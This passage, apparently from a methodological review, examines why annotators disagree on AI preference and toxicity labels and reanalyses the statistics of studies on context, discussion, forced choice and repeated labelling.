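One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%. The refusal rows also seem to overlap by design, since "safety" and "capabilities" describe why a chatbot refused, while the two rows on complying and refusing describe what the annotators were comparing. With samples of only 50 to 100 pairs, a figure of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points.

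Because the rows overlap, they give only upper and lower limits for taste. Verbosity, format or aesthetic taste played a part in at least 38% and at most 72% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, and in at least 44% and at most 98% of HelpSteer2's. Both lower limits are higher than the figure for any other single cause.

When a prompt is underspecified, annotators can disagree because they interpret the user's request differently, and the request sets the standard for a good response. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who thought the user wanted a description could reasonably prefer the first, and those who thought the user wanted a working imitation could prefer the second.

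The rate of differences in interpretation may be higher than 20% or 22%, because annotators can also understand the rating question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues noted this about the word "helpful". Two HelpSteer2 annotators could understand a prompt the same way and still rate different qualities, but someone reading only the prompt and responses could not tell.

### What the coders could not see

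*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most of these disagreements come from personal preferences and not from annotators' errors. The coding is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because no row covers annotators who misclicked, skimmed, or would have answered differently the next day. The "mistakes" row covers faults in the AI responses, such as false statements, which an annotator may have missed or thought unimportant.

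The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Two responses almost always differ somewhat in length or layout, so a coder can nearly always find a plausible reason for a disagreement. A sample of pairs on which annotators agreed would have provided a comparison. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, there would be little reason to attribute the disagreements to length.

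A small repeat test suggests that much of the disagreement comes from annotators' own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Two annotators with identical leanings and the same level of inconsistency would also fail to match about 32% of the time. Some of those mismatches would involve a tie, since participants could also rate the responses "about the same". Participants were least consistent when they had called a response only slightly better, and the researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

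That is a reason to trust slight preferences less than strong ones. The definition of a diverging pair excludes pairs in which every preference was slight, but includes pairs in which one annotator strongly preferred A and another slightly preferred B. The second annotator might have chosen A on another day, as people did with some of the repeated responses in PRISM.

### Whether taste is a value

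Some evidence suggests that differences in taste can be systematic. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of AI-written stories, and their agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.070). But for six of the seven, overall preferences followed their own judgements of at least one quality, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.83. Some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy.

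Random clicking would not produce such kappas, but a halo effect could, because a reader who likes a story may also rate it highly for clarity and everything else. Asking people to judge the stories again a month later would show whether their priorities stay the same.

So far, taste has counted as separate from values because it involves no moral question, but one could reasonably group the two together. Stevenson counted a dispute over where to eat as a disagreement in attitude, and preferring short answers is a similar attitude.

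The share of disagreements that reflect differences of values depends heavily on how values are defined. On the narrow definition, the clearest candidates are disagreements about safety and refusals. These appear in 20% to 41% of diverging pairs in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2 they appear in at most 4%, and probably fewer, since the sample had no safety disagreements and its few refusals were apparently about what the chatbot could do. If taste also counts as a value, HelpSteer2's share rises to at least 44%.

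The narrow definition is more useful for deciding what to do about a disagreement. A developer can let each user choose how long answers should be without making anyone else worse off, but letting each user decide whether the chatbot helps with dangerous requests would affect other people. In both kinds of disagreement, though, averaging the labels may produce a response that suits nobody.

Some apparent differences of taste may also come from different assumptions about who is asking. An annotator who imagines someone asking the necklace question in a shop might prefer the 53-word response, while one who imagines someone planning a wedding anniversary might prefer the 356-word one. If they would agree once they knew who was asking, they have no lasting disagreement about length. Disagreements about complexity are even more likely to have this cause, because the best explanation of Schrödinger's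 cat depends on how much physics the reader knows.

### Safety disagreements are not all moral

Even disagreements about safety, which look most like differences of values, can come from different beliefs about facts. Two annotators may both oppose cruelty to animals and still disagree about a response on disciplining pets because only one believes that physical punishment does lasting harm. Two people judging the game about overthrowing the government may disagree about whether the answer would help a real plotter.

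Annotators may also misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were told to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled those responses safe, but the policy was unclear about whether deflecting was enough.

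In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The groups may have disagreed about how bad it is to leave a false claim uncorrected, or about whether a gentle change of subject works.

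### The mix of causes depends on what annotators see

Safety appears in 16% of the MultiPref sample and in none of the HelpSteer2 sample, most likely because the prompts differ. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built for research on harmlessness. Even annotators with deeply opposed values would have few moral disagreements over answers to questions about necklaces and hot pots.

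Disagreement also depends on the responses being compared. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to vary in the values they expressed, such as tradition versus secular reasoning. For example, if a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one response might offer the comfort of faith and another might explain that healing takes time.

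People's choices varied widely within every country. Some of that spread would occur even if nobody cared about the values in the responses. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on a value scale and averaged each participant's scores. A typical participant probably saw about seven prompts per scale. If everyone chose at random among the three curated responses, about a quarter of participants would still average below 0.35 or above 0.65.

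The researchers generated sets of four responses by sampling the same AI model repeatedly, which is the usual method. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they asked a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Annotators who compare ordinary AI responses therefore rarely get to choose between moral outlooks. They may disagree mainly about length and layout because the responses differ in little else. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. The large share of taste in the two hand-coded samples is therefore a finding about those prompts and responses rather than about people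 in general.

### Experts disagree with each other too

Some disagreements may occur because trained annotators notice mistakes that others miss. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

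This doesn't show that expertise caused the reversals. Two pairs of ordinary annotators would also sometimes reach opposite verdicts, and Jha did not measure how often that happens when the four annotators are split into random pairs. Across the dataset, the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, presumably including many where only one of them called a tie. If experts mostly disagreed with crowdworkers because they knew the right answer, they would probably agree with each other more often. The screening also relied partly on degrees, which don't indicate whether someone wants a long answer.

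### When both responses are acceptable

An annotator who has to choose one response may think both are fine. Suppose four people accept both letters to the landlord, but two pick the short one and two pick the long one. The dataset records an even split, just as it would if two of them found the long letter useless and the other two found the short one rude. A forced choice can therefore make people who accept the same responses look opposed. MultiPref allows ties, which reduces the problem, but an annotator can call one response better and still be happy with the other.

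In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI responses separately as acceptable or not, instead of making them choose between responses. The study used 107 prompts on contentious local subjects, including religion, language and work. Three participants judged the three responses to each prompt and gave a short reason for each judgment. The researchers told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept any number of responses.

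On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted at least two of the responses. A system that keeps one winner per prompt would discard the others. Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded responses often reflect different cultural, historical or regional perspectives. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

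The 79% does not support the cultural claim by itself, because participants accepted most of what they saw: 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. Suppose that each participant had accepted each response at random with that probability, *p* = 0.649. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response is

*q* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses reach that majority is

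3*q*² − 2*q*³ ≈ 0.805

Random acceptance would therefore produce the pattern on about 80% of prompts. It comes close to several of the study's other results too.

| Result | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Prompts with two or more unanimously accepted responses | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Occasions when a participant accepted all three responses | 26.5% | 27.3% |
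| Occasions when a participant accepted exactly two | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Occasions when a participant accepted exactly one | 28.0% | 24.0% |

Participants probably did not answer at random. They may have read carefully and found most responses good enough. But the counts would look much the same either way, so we cannot tell from them whether people accepted several responses because of different cultural perspectives.

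Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance. Participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to pick ones that the majority also accepted. Their rates of matching the majority ranged from 71% to 100%, but chance alone would produce a rate of 88%, because once a participant accepts a response, only one of the other two has to accept it for a majority.

Tie-breaking is another, simpler explanation for why one response often looked dominant. When the researchers kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, response A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, even though B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place. If ties went to whichever response came first, A would win about 56 times even if acceptances were random.

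The evidence for cultural perspectives therefore has to come from the written reasons, and the paper's four examples give mixed support. In one, participants accepted a response that interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, which plainly depends on cultural knowledge. In another, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they accepted a response because it balanced principle with career obligations and offered realistic options, reasons that people in many countries might give.

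The responses may also have been too similar to test the claim properly. The team designed them to agree with the user, disagree, or take a balanced position, but the AI models often gave cautious answers to sensitive prompts. Someone who accepts two cautious answers has not necessarily endorsed two perspectives. Still, participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, so a forced choice is a poor record of what people find acceptable.

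## What happens when annotators get more context or discuss the item

For most of the evidence so far, researchers had to infer the causes of disagreement from existing labels. An experiment can test one cause directly. If two people disagree about "Great parking, mate" because neither can see the photo above it, showing them the photo should help them agree. If they still disagree, missing context was not the only cause. Discussion can also test whether annotators disagree because one of them knows something the others don't, since that annotator can tell them.

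### Different labels or closer agreement

New information can change the average label, so that annotators call more or fewer comments toxic. It can also make annotators agree more often. Papers often report only the change in the average label, which doesn't imply that agreement increased.

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) includes three YouTube comments that show how context can affect labels and agreement differently. Two annotators labelled each comment by itself, and two labelled it within its discussion thread. Both annotators who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" by itself labelled it acceptable, while both who saw it under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress labelled it violent, so context changed the label but not the level of agreement. "Take your country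 back my fellow citizens!" split the first pair, but both annotators who saw it in an aggressive thread on a right-wing populist channel labelled it violent. Context made the labels for the third comment, about purging the "deep state", more severe, but each pair was still split.

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Roß, Rist and colleagues, 2016) found that showing people a definition of hate speech moved their opinions towards the definition but did not improve agreement.

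Percentage agreement can also rise simply because annotators call fewer comments abusive when they see context. If context cuts the share that each annotator calls abusive from 18% to 10%, two people labelling at random at those rates would go from agreeing 70% of the time to 82%. A fair comparison therefore needs kappa or alpha both with and without context.

### Showing the conversation

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gave crowdworkers comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, either alone or with the previous comment and the discussion's title. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) took comments that an earlier project's annotators had judged alone and showed them to new annotators with the previous comment. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli,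 2021) showed annotators all the retrievable earlier tweets in a thread, and Ljubešić and colleagues showed whole YouTube threads. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Study | Items | Labels without context, then with it | Agreement without context, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | 250 Wikipedia comments | 4.4% toxic, then 6.4% | – |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large set | 10,000 Wikipedia comments without context and 10,000 others with it | 0.6% toxic, then 1.5% | alpha 0.72, then 0.70 |
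| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | toxicity score fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6% | –, then 92% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 18% abusive, then 10% | –, then 86% |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 YouTube comments | 26% unacceptable, then 28% | alpha 0.58, then 0.62 |

In the small Wikipedia set, 13 labels changed (5.2%), nine to toxic with context and four to non-toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the increase is statistically significant, but if each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. Two panels of three people would also disagree about some comments even if both saw the same text. The large set is better evidence that context raised the share of toxic labels, although it can't show which labels changed, because the two groups labelled different comments.

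The changes that Xenos and colleagues found partly reflect panel size. Each comment's score was the share of annotators who called it toxic, and ten people rated it without context but only five with it. Suppose that 2% of readers would call a comment toxic with or without context. A panel of ten would include at least one such reader 18% of the time, and a panel of five 10% of the time. Across many comments like this, about seven scores would fall for every four that rose when context was added, even if context had no effect. Xenos and colleagues observed about ten falls for every four rises. When they converted each score to a yes or no, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same.

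The change was much larger for tweets, and the comparison was better because Menini and colleagues recruited from the same pool of workers and used the same guidelines for both rounds, about three months apart. Much of the difference came from swearing. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled "abusive" was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" sounds aggressive by itself but was a joke about a phone call described in the previous tweet. The number of tweets labelled "abusive" fell more in longer threads, by 56% when annotators saw six or more earlier tweets, compared with 42% when they saw one.

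By contrast, annotators rated Wikipedia and YouTube comments as more toxic when they saw the context, probably because context there more often reveals hostility that isn't apparent from the comment alone. For example, "Great argument!" sounds like a compliment until the reader sees that it replies to a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

Context can also change a label without making the text any clearer. One comment asked another user, "are you just revealing your innate bigotry and racism?" Without context, 70% of annotators called it toxic. None did when they could see that it was a reply to a complaint that foreigners had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same here. The accusation means much the same thing either way, but the earlier comment gave annotators a reason to think it was deserved. Whether a deserved insult is still toxic is a question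 of values, so a label that changes with context may depend on values as well as information.

### The same annotators with and without the thread

Only two rows of the table compare agreement with and without context. The Wikipedia figures come from 123 texts. If those were typical, only one or two were toxic, which is too few for a reliable score. The 86% agreement on tweets with context corresponds to an alpha of only between about 0.24 and 0.5, because so few of the tweets were abusive.

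Ljubešić and colleagues designed their experiment to measure agreement. Their annotators were ten master's students in Ljubljana who had each labelled about 52,000 comments in earlier projects. The students sorted comments into acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. In the first round, they read whole threads in order. Two weeks later, they labelled isolated comments in random order, and nobody labelled the same comment twice.

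The median alpha between one student and the others was 0.582 without context and 0.617 with it, and eight of the ten students agreed more with their colleagues when they had context (p = 0.014). Because alpha measures disagreement relative to chance, this means that context removed about 8% of the disagreement:

1 − (1 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.582) ≈ 0.08

The effect was larger for replies, where alpha rose from 0.548 to 0.600 and about 12% of the disagreement disappeared. For comments that started a thread, alpha rose only from 0.607 to 0.617, which was not statistically significant. This is what we would expect if context helped by supplying missing information, since replies depend more on earlier comments.

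The added context may not explain all of even this modest gain. Students who labelled the same thread in order had just read the same comments, so any effect of one comment on the next would have pushed their labels in the same direction, whereas in random order it would have pushed them apart. The students may also have been more bored in the second round, when they labelled the isolated comments. The researchers chose this order so that extra practice would work against their hypothesis, but boredom would have worked in its favour.

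### Telling annotators who wrote the tweet

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested whether annotators judge African American English differently when they have information about the dialect or the author's race. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw a program's guess about its dialect, and the third saw the tweet with a note that the author was probably Black, which the program had inferred from the dialect.

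The workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers scored the answers as 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The table shows the results for tweets in African American English.

| What workers saw | Average score, offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Yes", offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.55 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
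| Tweet and likely dialect | 0.44 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 0.44 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of how much the tweet might offend others, but only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of how much it offended them. This fits the idea that an annotator's identity matters partly because of what it helps them know, and that a sentence of context can supply some of that knowledge.

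However, the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and that one form of the n-word is considered harmless in African American English. In the race version, the worked examples marked tweets by Black authors containing such words as not toxic. Workers could therefore have learned something about the tweets, adopted the researchers' rule, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues note that some people may also have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced. A fourth group that saw only the likely dialect or race, without this guidance, would have helped to separate these explanations.

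The paper also doesn't show whether the workers agreed more, because it gives only one kappa per question for the whole experiment: 0.48 for offence to anyone and 0.30 for offence to the worker. In-group annotators still disagreed when Chance and colleagues fixed the author's identity, so knowing who the author is doesn't guarantee agreement.

A similar experiment would suit preference labels. Researchers could tell annotators that the person asking about a gold or silver necklace is standing in a shop and see whether those who preferred the long answer switch to the short one.

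### Measuring uncertainty separately from disagreement

An annotator who scores a comment 4 out of 7 may be certain of that score or may have no idea. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguished these cases by asking each annotator to mark the lowest and highest levels of toxicity they would accept for a comment, with other comments as reference points along the scale. A wide range means that the annotator is unsure. Two narrow ranges far apart mean that both annotators are sure but disagree.

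A comment's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. The disagreement score is based on how much the ranges overlap, with a correction for width, because wide ranges often overlap by chance. If annotator *i* gives a range from *l<sub>i</sub>* to *u<sub>i</sub>* on a scale from 0 to 1, that annotator's agreement with annotator *j* is

overlap / (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *l<sub>i</sub>*) − (*u<sub>j</sub>* − *l<sub>j</sub>*)

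The first term is the share of *i*'s range that *j* also accepts, and the second is the share expected if *j* had placed a range of the same width at random. For example, if one person gives 0.2 to 0.6 and the other gives 0.4 to 0.8, each range is 0.4 wide and half of it overlaps the other, so their agreement is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, slightly better than chance. To get the disagreement score, Chen and Zhang added up each annotator's agreement with all the others, averaged these totals across annotators and reversed the sign.

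The study used 50 comments from the Wikipedia data of Pavlopoulos and colleagues. One group of 25 workers saw only the comments, a second group also saw the previous comment, and a third saw no context but received five extra guidelines. Each comment had five ratings per group. The guidelines came from other workers, who had compared their ratings in live text chats and had to propose a general rule before leaving. One rule was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

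For the 10% of comments with the highest ambiguity scores, seeing the previous comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the 10% with the highest disagreement scores, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. But each group contained only five of the 50 comments, chosen because their first scores were so high. Some of those scores were presumably high by chance, because the five people who rated the comment were unusually hesitant or divided. Such scores would tend to fall when five new people rated the comment, even if nothing else had changed.

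The experiment partly checks for this. Every group consisted of new people, so luck should have lowered the scores under both treatments. But the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the five most ambiguous comments, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the five most disputed. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the falls of 25.7% and 11.2%. It could still account for part of them, because it may have lowered the other two scores by too little to be statistically significant. Having a new group rate the comments without guidelines or context would have shown how much luck contributed.

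When everyone in a group saw the previous comment for all 50 items, ambiguity fell but disagreement rose by 3.54%. The rise was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.026). Chen and Zhang suggest that context made the situation clearer but brought out new disagreements about what toxicity means.

A simpler explanation is that measured disagreement can rise even if nobody's view changes. Suppose the two annotators in the example become more confident and narrow their ranges to 0.3–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. The midpoints are still 0.4 and 0.6, but the ranges no longer overlap, and the agreement score falls from 0.1 to −0.2. Context would then have revealed a disagreement that their uncertainty had hidden. Under either explanation, the annotators became surer of their answers without moving closer together.

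The guidelines had no significant effect across all 50 comments. That isn't surprising, since a rule about policies helps with few comments, and people can still disagree about what counts as condescending when a rule tells them that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic.

### Discussing the item

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) had the same people discuss items and then rate them, unlike that experiment, where different people did the rating. The 316 crowdworkers in the main experiment did one of two tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Neither task concerns toxicity, but sarcasm, like toxicity, lacks agreed boundaries, while the second task has official guidelines.

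Workers first labelled the texts on their own. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of text chat, each person privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, which left 308 groups to analyse, about a third of them pairs. The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

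Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members attributed their disagreement to a subjective case, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' model, if everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of resolution were about 0.12 times as high as if nobody did. For each of the other two reasons, they were about 0.23 times as high. These reasons may help to recognise disagreements that facts won't settle, but workers chose them after the discussion, knowing how it had gone, and calling a case subjective is a natural way to explain a failed argument.

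Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm, the more subjective task, but once they discussed a case, they were not clearly less likely to reach agreement than in the other task. They could settle individual cases without an agreed definition of sarcasm.

Discussion also made workers less likely to attribute disagreement to missing context. In the task about people and places, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% gave that reason afterwards. The instructions told them to avoid inferences based on missing information, so some had probably been looking for facts that the task didn't require.

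In two toxicity projects, discussion settled most of the disagreements over the random sample of Bluesky posts and over Bell and colleagues' short recordings. However, both teams had a practical reason to agree because they had a dataset to finish.

### Does agreement mean that information was missing?

People who agree after a discussion may have learned something, or they may have just given in. Schaekermann and colleagues looked for signs of conformity in 136 groups that began split two against one. About half ended with everyone choosing the original majority's label, which they took as evidence that their method discouraged conformity.

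The test can't show that, because the other half combines groups that stayed divided with groups that the lone dissenter won over. Suppose 50% of groups joined the majority, 45% stayed divided and 5% joined the dissenter. The test would give about the same result, even though ten of every eleven groups that reached agreement had followed the majority. The researchers also offered a $0.50 bonus whenever everyone in a group voted for the experts' answer. That was half the pay for a whole stage of the experiment, so workers had a reason to vote together.

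The 25 sentences about people and places that had an official answer provide better evidence against conformity. Workers labeled these more accurately after a discussion, but did not improve significantly when they only reconsidered their answers, or when they saw how others had voted but could not talk to them. The two comparison groups were small, with 24 and 26 people, but the result suggests that the arguments helped, and not just the knowledge of being outvoted. This check is harder to run on toxicity labels because there may be no correct answer to compare them with.

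Discussion can also produce agreement by creating a rule. The guidelines in *Judgment Sieve* reduced disagreement among people who had not taken part in the chats, so conformity can't explain the reduction. But a rule that statements about policies are not toxic gives annotators no new information about a comment. They can apply it without changing their minds, as with the prescriptive instructions of Röttger and colleagues.

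Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people for their private opinions a few weeks later. If group members had only conformed, they would tend to return to their original labels. If they had learned a fact about one comment, they would keep their new label for it but would not necessarily agree more about similar comments. If they had adopted a rule, they would agree more about similar comments when asked to apply it, but might still differ when asked what they personally thought.

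### Does surviving disagreement mean that values differ?

Disagreement that remains after annotators get more context can still come from missing information, because these experiments supplied only a small part of what an annotator might need. One previous comment doesn't explain a slang term, a private joke or the history between two users. In the YouTube data, the most extreme changes between "acceptable" and "violent" usually depended on the video and the whole discussion rather than the few replies around a comment, so an experiment that showed only the previous comment would have missed them.

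Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from annotators labeling the same item differently at different times, as Abercrombie and colleagues found in their bilingual study. Context can't remove this inconsistency if a person's threshold shifts from day to day. None of these context experiments asked annotators to label the same comment twice under the same conditions, so their results mix this inconsistency with lasting differences between people.

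Giving annotators more context also has a practical limit. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed crowdworkers more of the earlier conversation, the workers tended to ignore it. The researchers went back to showing one previous comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the comment being labelled, to make sure that workers read it.

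## How much disagreement comes from information and how much from values

An experiment that gives annotators more context or lets them discuss a text tests one possible cause of disagreement, so it can't show how the disagreement in a whole dataset divides between information and values. Two other methods produce percentages. Researchers can read the disputed texts and record why annotators probably disagreed, or they can ask the same annotators again and measure how much of the disagreement lasts. The results look incompatible, because a hand count of offensive tweets attributed almost none of the disagreement to error, while repeated hate speech labels suggest that most disagreement comes from annotators changing their answers.

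### A hand count of 2,574 tweets

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, studied English tweets about covid-19, US presidential elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. A trained linguist read 2,574 tweets that the workers had disagreed about and recorded the most likely main cause of each disagreement.

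| Main cause | Example | Split 3–2 | Split 4–1 | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" | 996 | 703 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity | "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence" | 302 | 201 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" | 218 | 142 | 14.0% |
| Sloppy annotation | "In a singular voice, art across the world..", labelled offensive | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

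The paper defines subjectivity as disagreement due to annotators' identity, beliefs and background. At face value, then, two-thirds of the disagreement comes from differences between annotators, a third from unclear texts, and very little from careless work.

The linguist coded the tweets rather than the people who had labelled them, so the 66% can't be read as the share of disagreement due to values. Xu and Jurgens point out that the scheme treats an annotator's identity as something to infer from the text.

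This matters most for the most common subtype, "personal bias", which was the main cause for 42% of the roughly 1,750 coded tweets in the dataset's test set. (Swearing accounted for another 24% and threatening language for 2%.) According to the paper, coders can infer personal bias when a tweet is about a divisive topic, such as politics, covid-19 or social movements, which are the dataset's three topics. The coding guide is a little narrower, asking for loaded words such as "racist" or "clown", or critical opinions on matters such as masks. But a tweet containing the word "clown" can divide people for some other reason. Sandri and colleagues suggest that the workers who accepted certain attacks on Trump were probably Biden supporters, which is plausible but a guess from the labels.

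The linguist also didn't code the tweets on which all five workers agreed, so we don't know how many of those contain the same features. At least one of them, which all five called offensive, has a swear word in front of "insanity". If swearing is nearly as common in the unanimous tweets as in the others, it explains less of the disagreement than we would infer from the count.

### Causes without a category

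Sandri and colleagues mention poorly described guidelines as a possible cause of disagreement, but none of their four categories covers them. Harvey and colleagues distinguish incomplete instructions from items with too little information. Whether "offensive" covers casual swearing is a question about the label that a team could settle with one line of instructions. Under Sandri and colleagues' scheme, however, someone coding "2nd wave about to be a bitch" has to call it subjectivity. Some of the 24% for swearing therefore probably comes from annotators interpreting "offensive" differently.

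Other tweets may have been misclassified in the opposite direction. "Trump is a walking petri dish" counts as ambiguity because it is a metaphor, and the coding guide treats nicknames such as "bunker boy" similarly. But almost anyone would see whom these mock. If workers disagreed about them, it was more likely over whether mocking a president in this way is offensive, which is closer to a difference of values.

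About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, but the counts include only the one the linguist listed first. Subjectivity shared a tweet with another cause more often than any other category, usually with missing information. If subjectivity was listed first for every tweet with several causes, it was the only cause for 66 − 40 = 26% of all the tweets. Even if the linguist's judgements were all right, the share of splits due to subjectivity alone could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

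A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two linguists had a kappa of 0.591. If that score refers to the four main categories, and the sample had the same mix of categories as the full set, they chose different main causes for about one tweet in five.

### Why the count found so little error

The figure of 0.5% for sloppy work is low for two reasons. The makers of the original dataset had used strict quality control to exclude careless workers, as Sandri and colleagues note. The category also covers only labels that are plainly wrong. If a worker skimmed a sarcastic tweet and guessed, the linguist would see a sarcastic tweet with a split vote and record ambiguity instead of sloppy work.

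When the annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed their disagreements over eight questions about what each comment implied, mistakes alone explained about a fifth of those disagreements. Mistakes explained nearly half of the disagreements about whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative.

That comparison isn't fair, because these annotators had a long and complicated form, which gave them more chances to make mistakes than a yes-or-no question would. They could also see their colleagues' answers during the review, which may have persuaded them that a defensible answer was wrong. Still, an annotator can often recognise a mistake that an outsider would take for an opinion, so an outsider's count will tend to miss such mistakes.

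### What a forced choice hides

Repeated labels avoid the coder's guesswork. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out exactly what repeated preference labels can and can't reveal. If each annotator could choose many times between the short and long letters to the landlord about the boiler, with no memory of earlier answers, three quantities would describe the choices of the whole population of annotators.

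The average preference is how far the population leans towards one letter overall. Persistent disagreement is how much people's usual leanings differ. Hidden non-answers occur when someone has no preference or can't compare the two, but the form requires them to pick one.

In symbols, a person of type *z* has no preference with probability *a*(*z*). The person's leaning, *m*(*z*), is the probability of preferring the short letter minus the probability of preferring the long one. It runs from −1 (always the long letter) to 1 (always the short one). Then:

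*μ* = the average of *m*(*z*) across people (average preference)

*τ* = the variance of *m*(*z*) across people (persistent disagreement)

*α* = the average of *a*(*z*) across people (hidden non-answers)

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference choose either option with equal probability. The share of choices for the short letter is then (1 + *μ*)/2, which does not depend on *τ* or *α*. A dataset that records only one forced choice from each anonymous annotator therefore contains information only about the average preference.

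Three very different populations can therefore produce the same 50/50 split.

| Population | *τ* | *α* | Two people disagree | One person changes on a repeat | The response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference each time, but it is equally likely to be either letter | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | average out the noise |
| Half always want the short letter and half always want the long one | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | give each user their own kind of letter |
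| Nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | ask for more information, or don't choose |

Collecting more anonymous forced choices doesn't help distinguish populations that produce the same split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on these choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of two such populations, even with a million labels. Asking the same people again identifies the population with two firm camps, but the noisy population and the one without preferences still look alike. A "no preference" button identifies the population without preferences, but then the noisy population looks like the divided one. A team needs both methods to tell all three apart.

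Lopsided votes have the same problem. If the short letter wins 60% of the choices, *μ* is 0.2. Six people in ten might always want it and the other four never want it, which makes *τ* 0.96. Or two people in ten might want it while the other eight don't care and split evenly, which makes *α* 0.8. In general, *α* can be anything up to 1 − |*μ*|, and *τ* can be anything up to 1 − *α* − *μ*².

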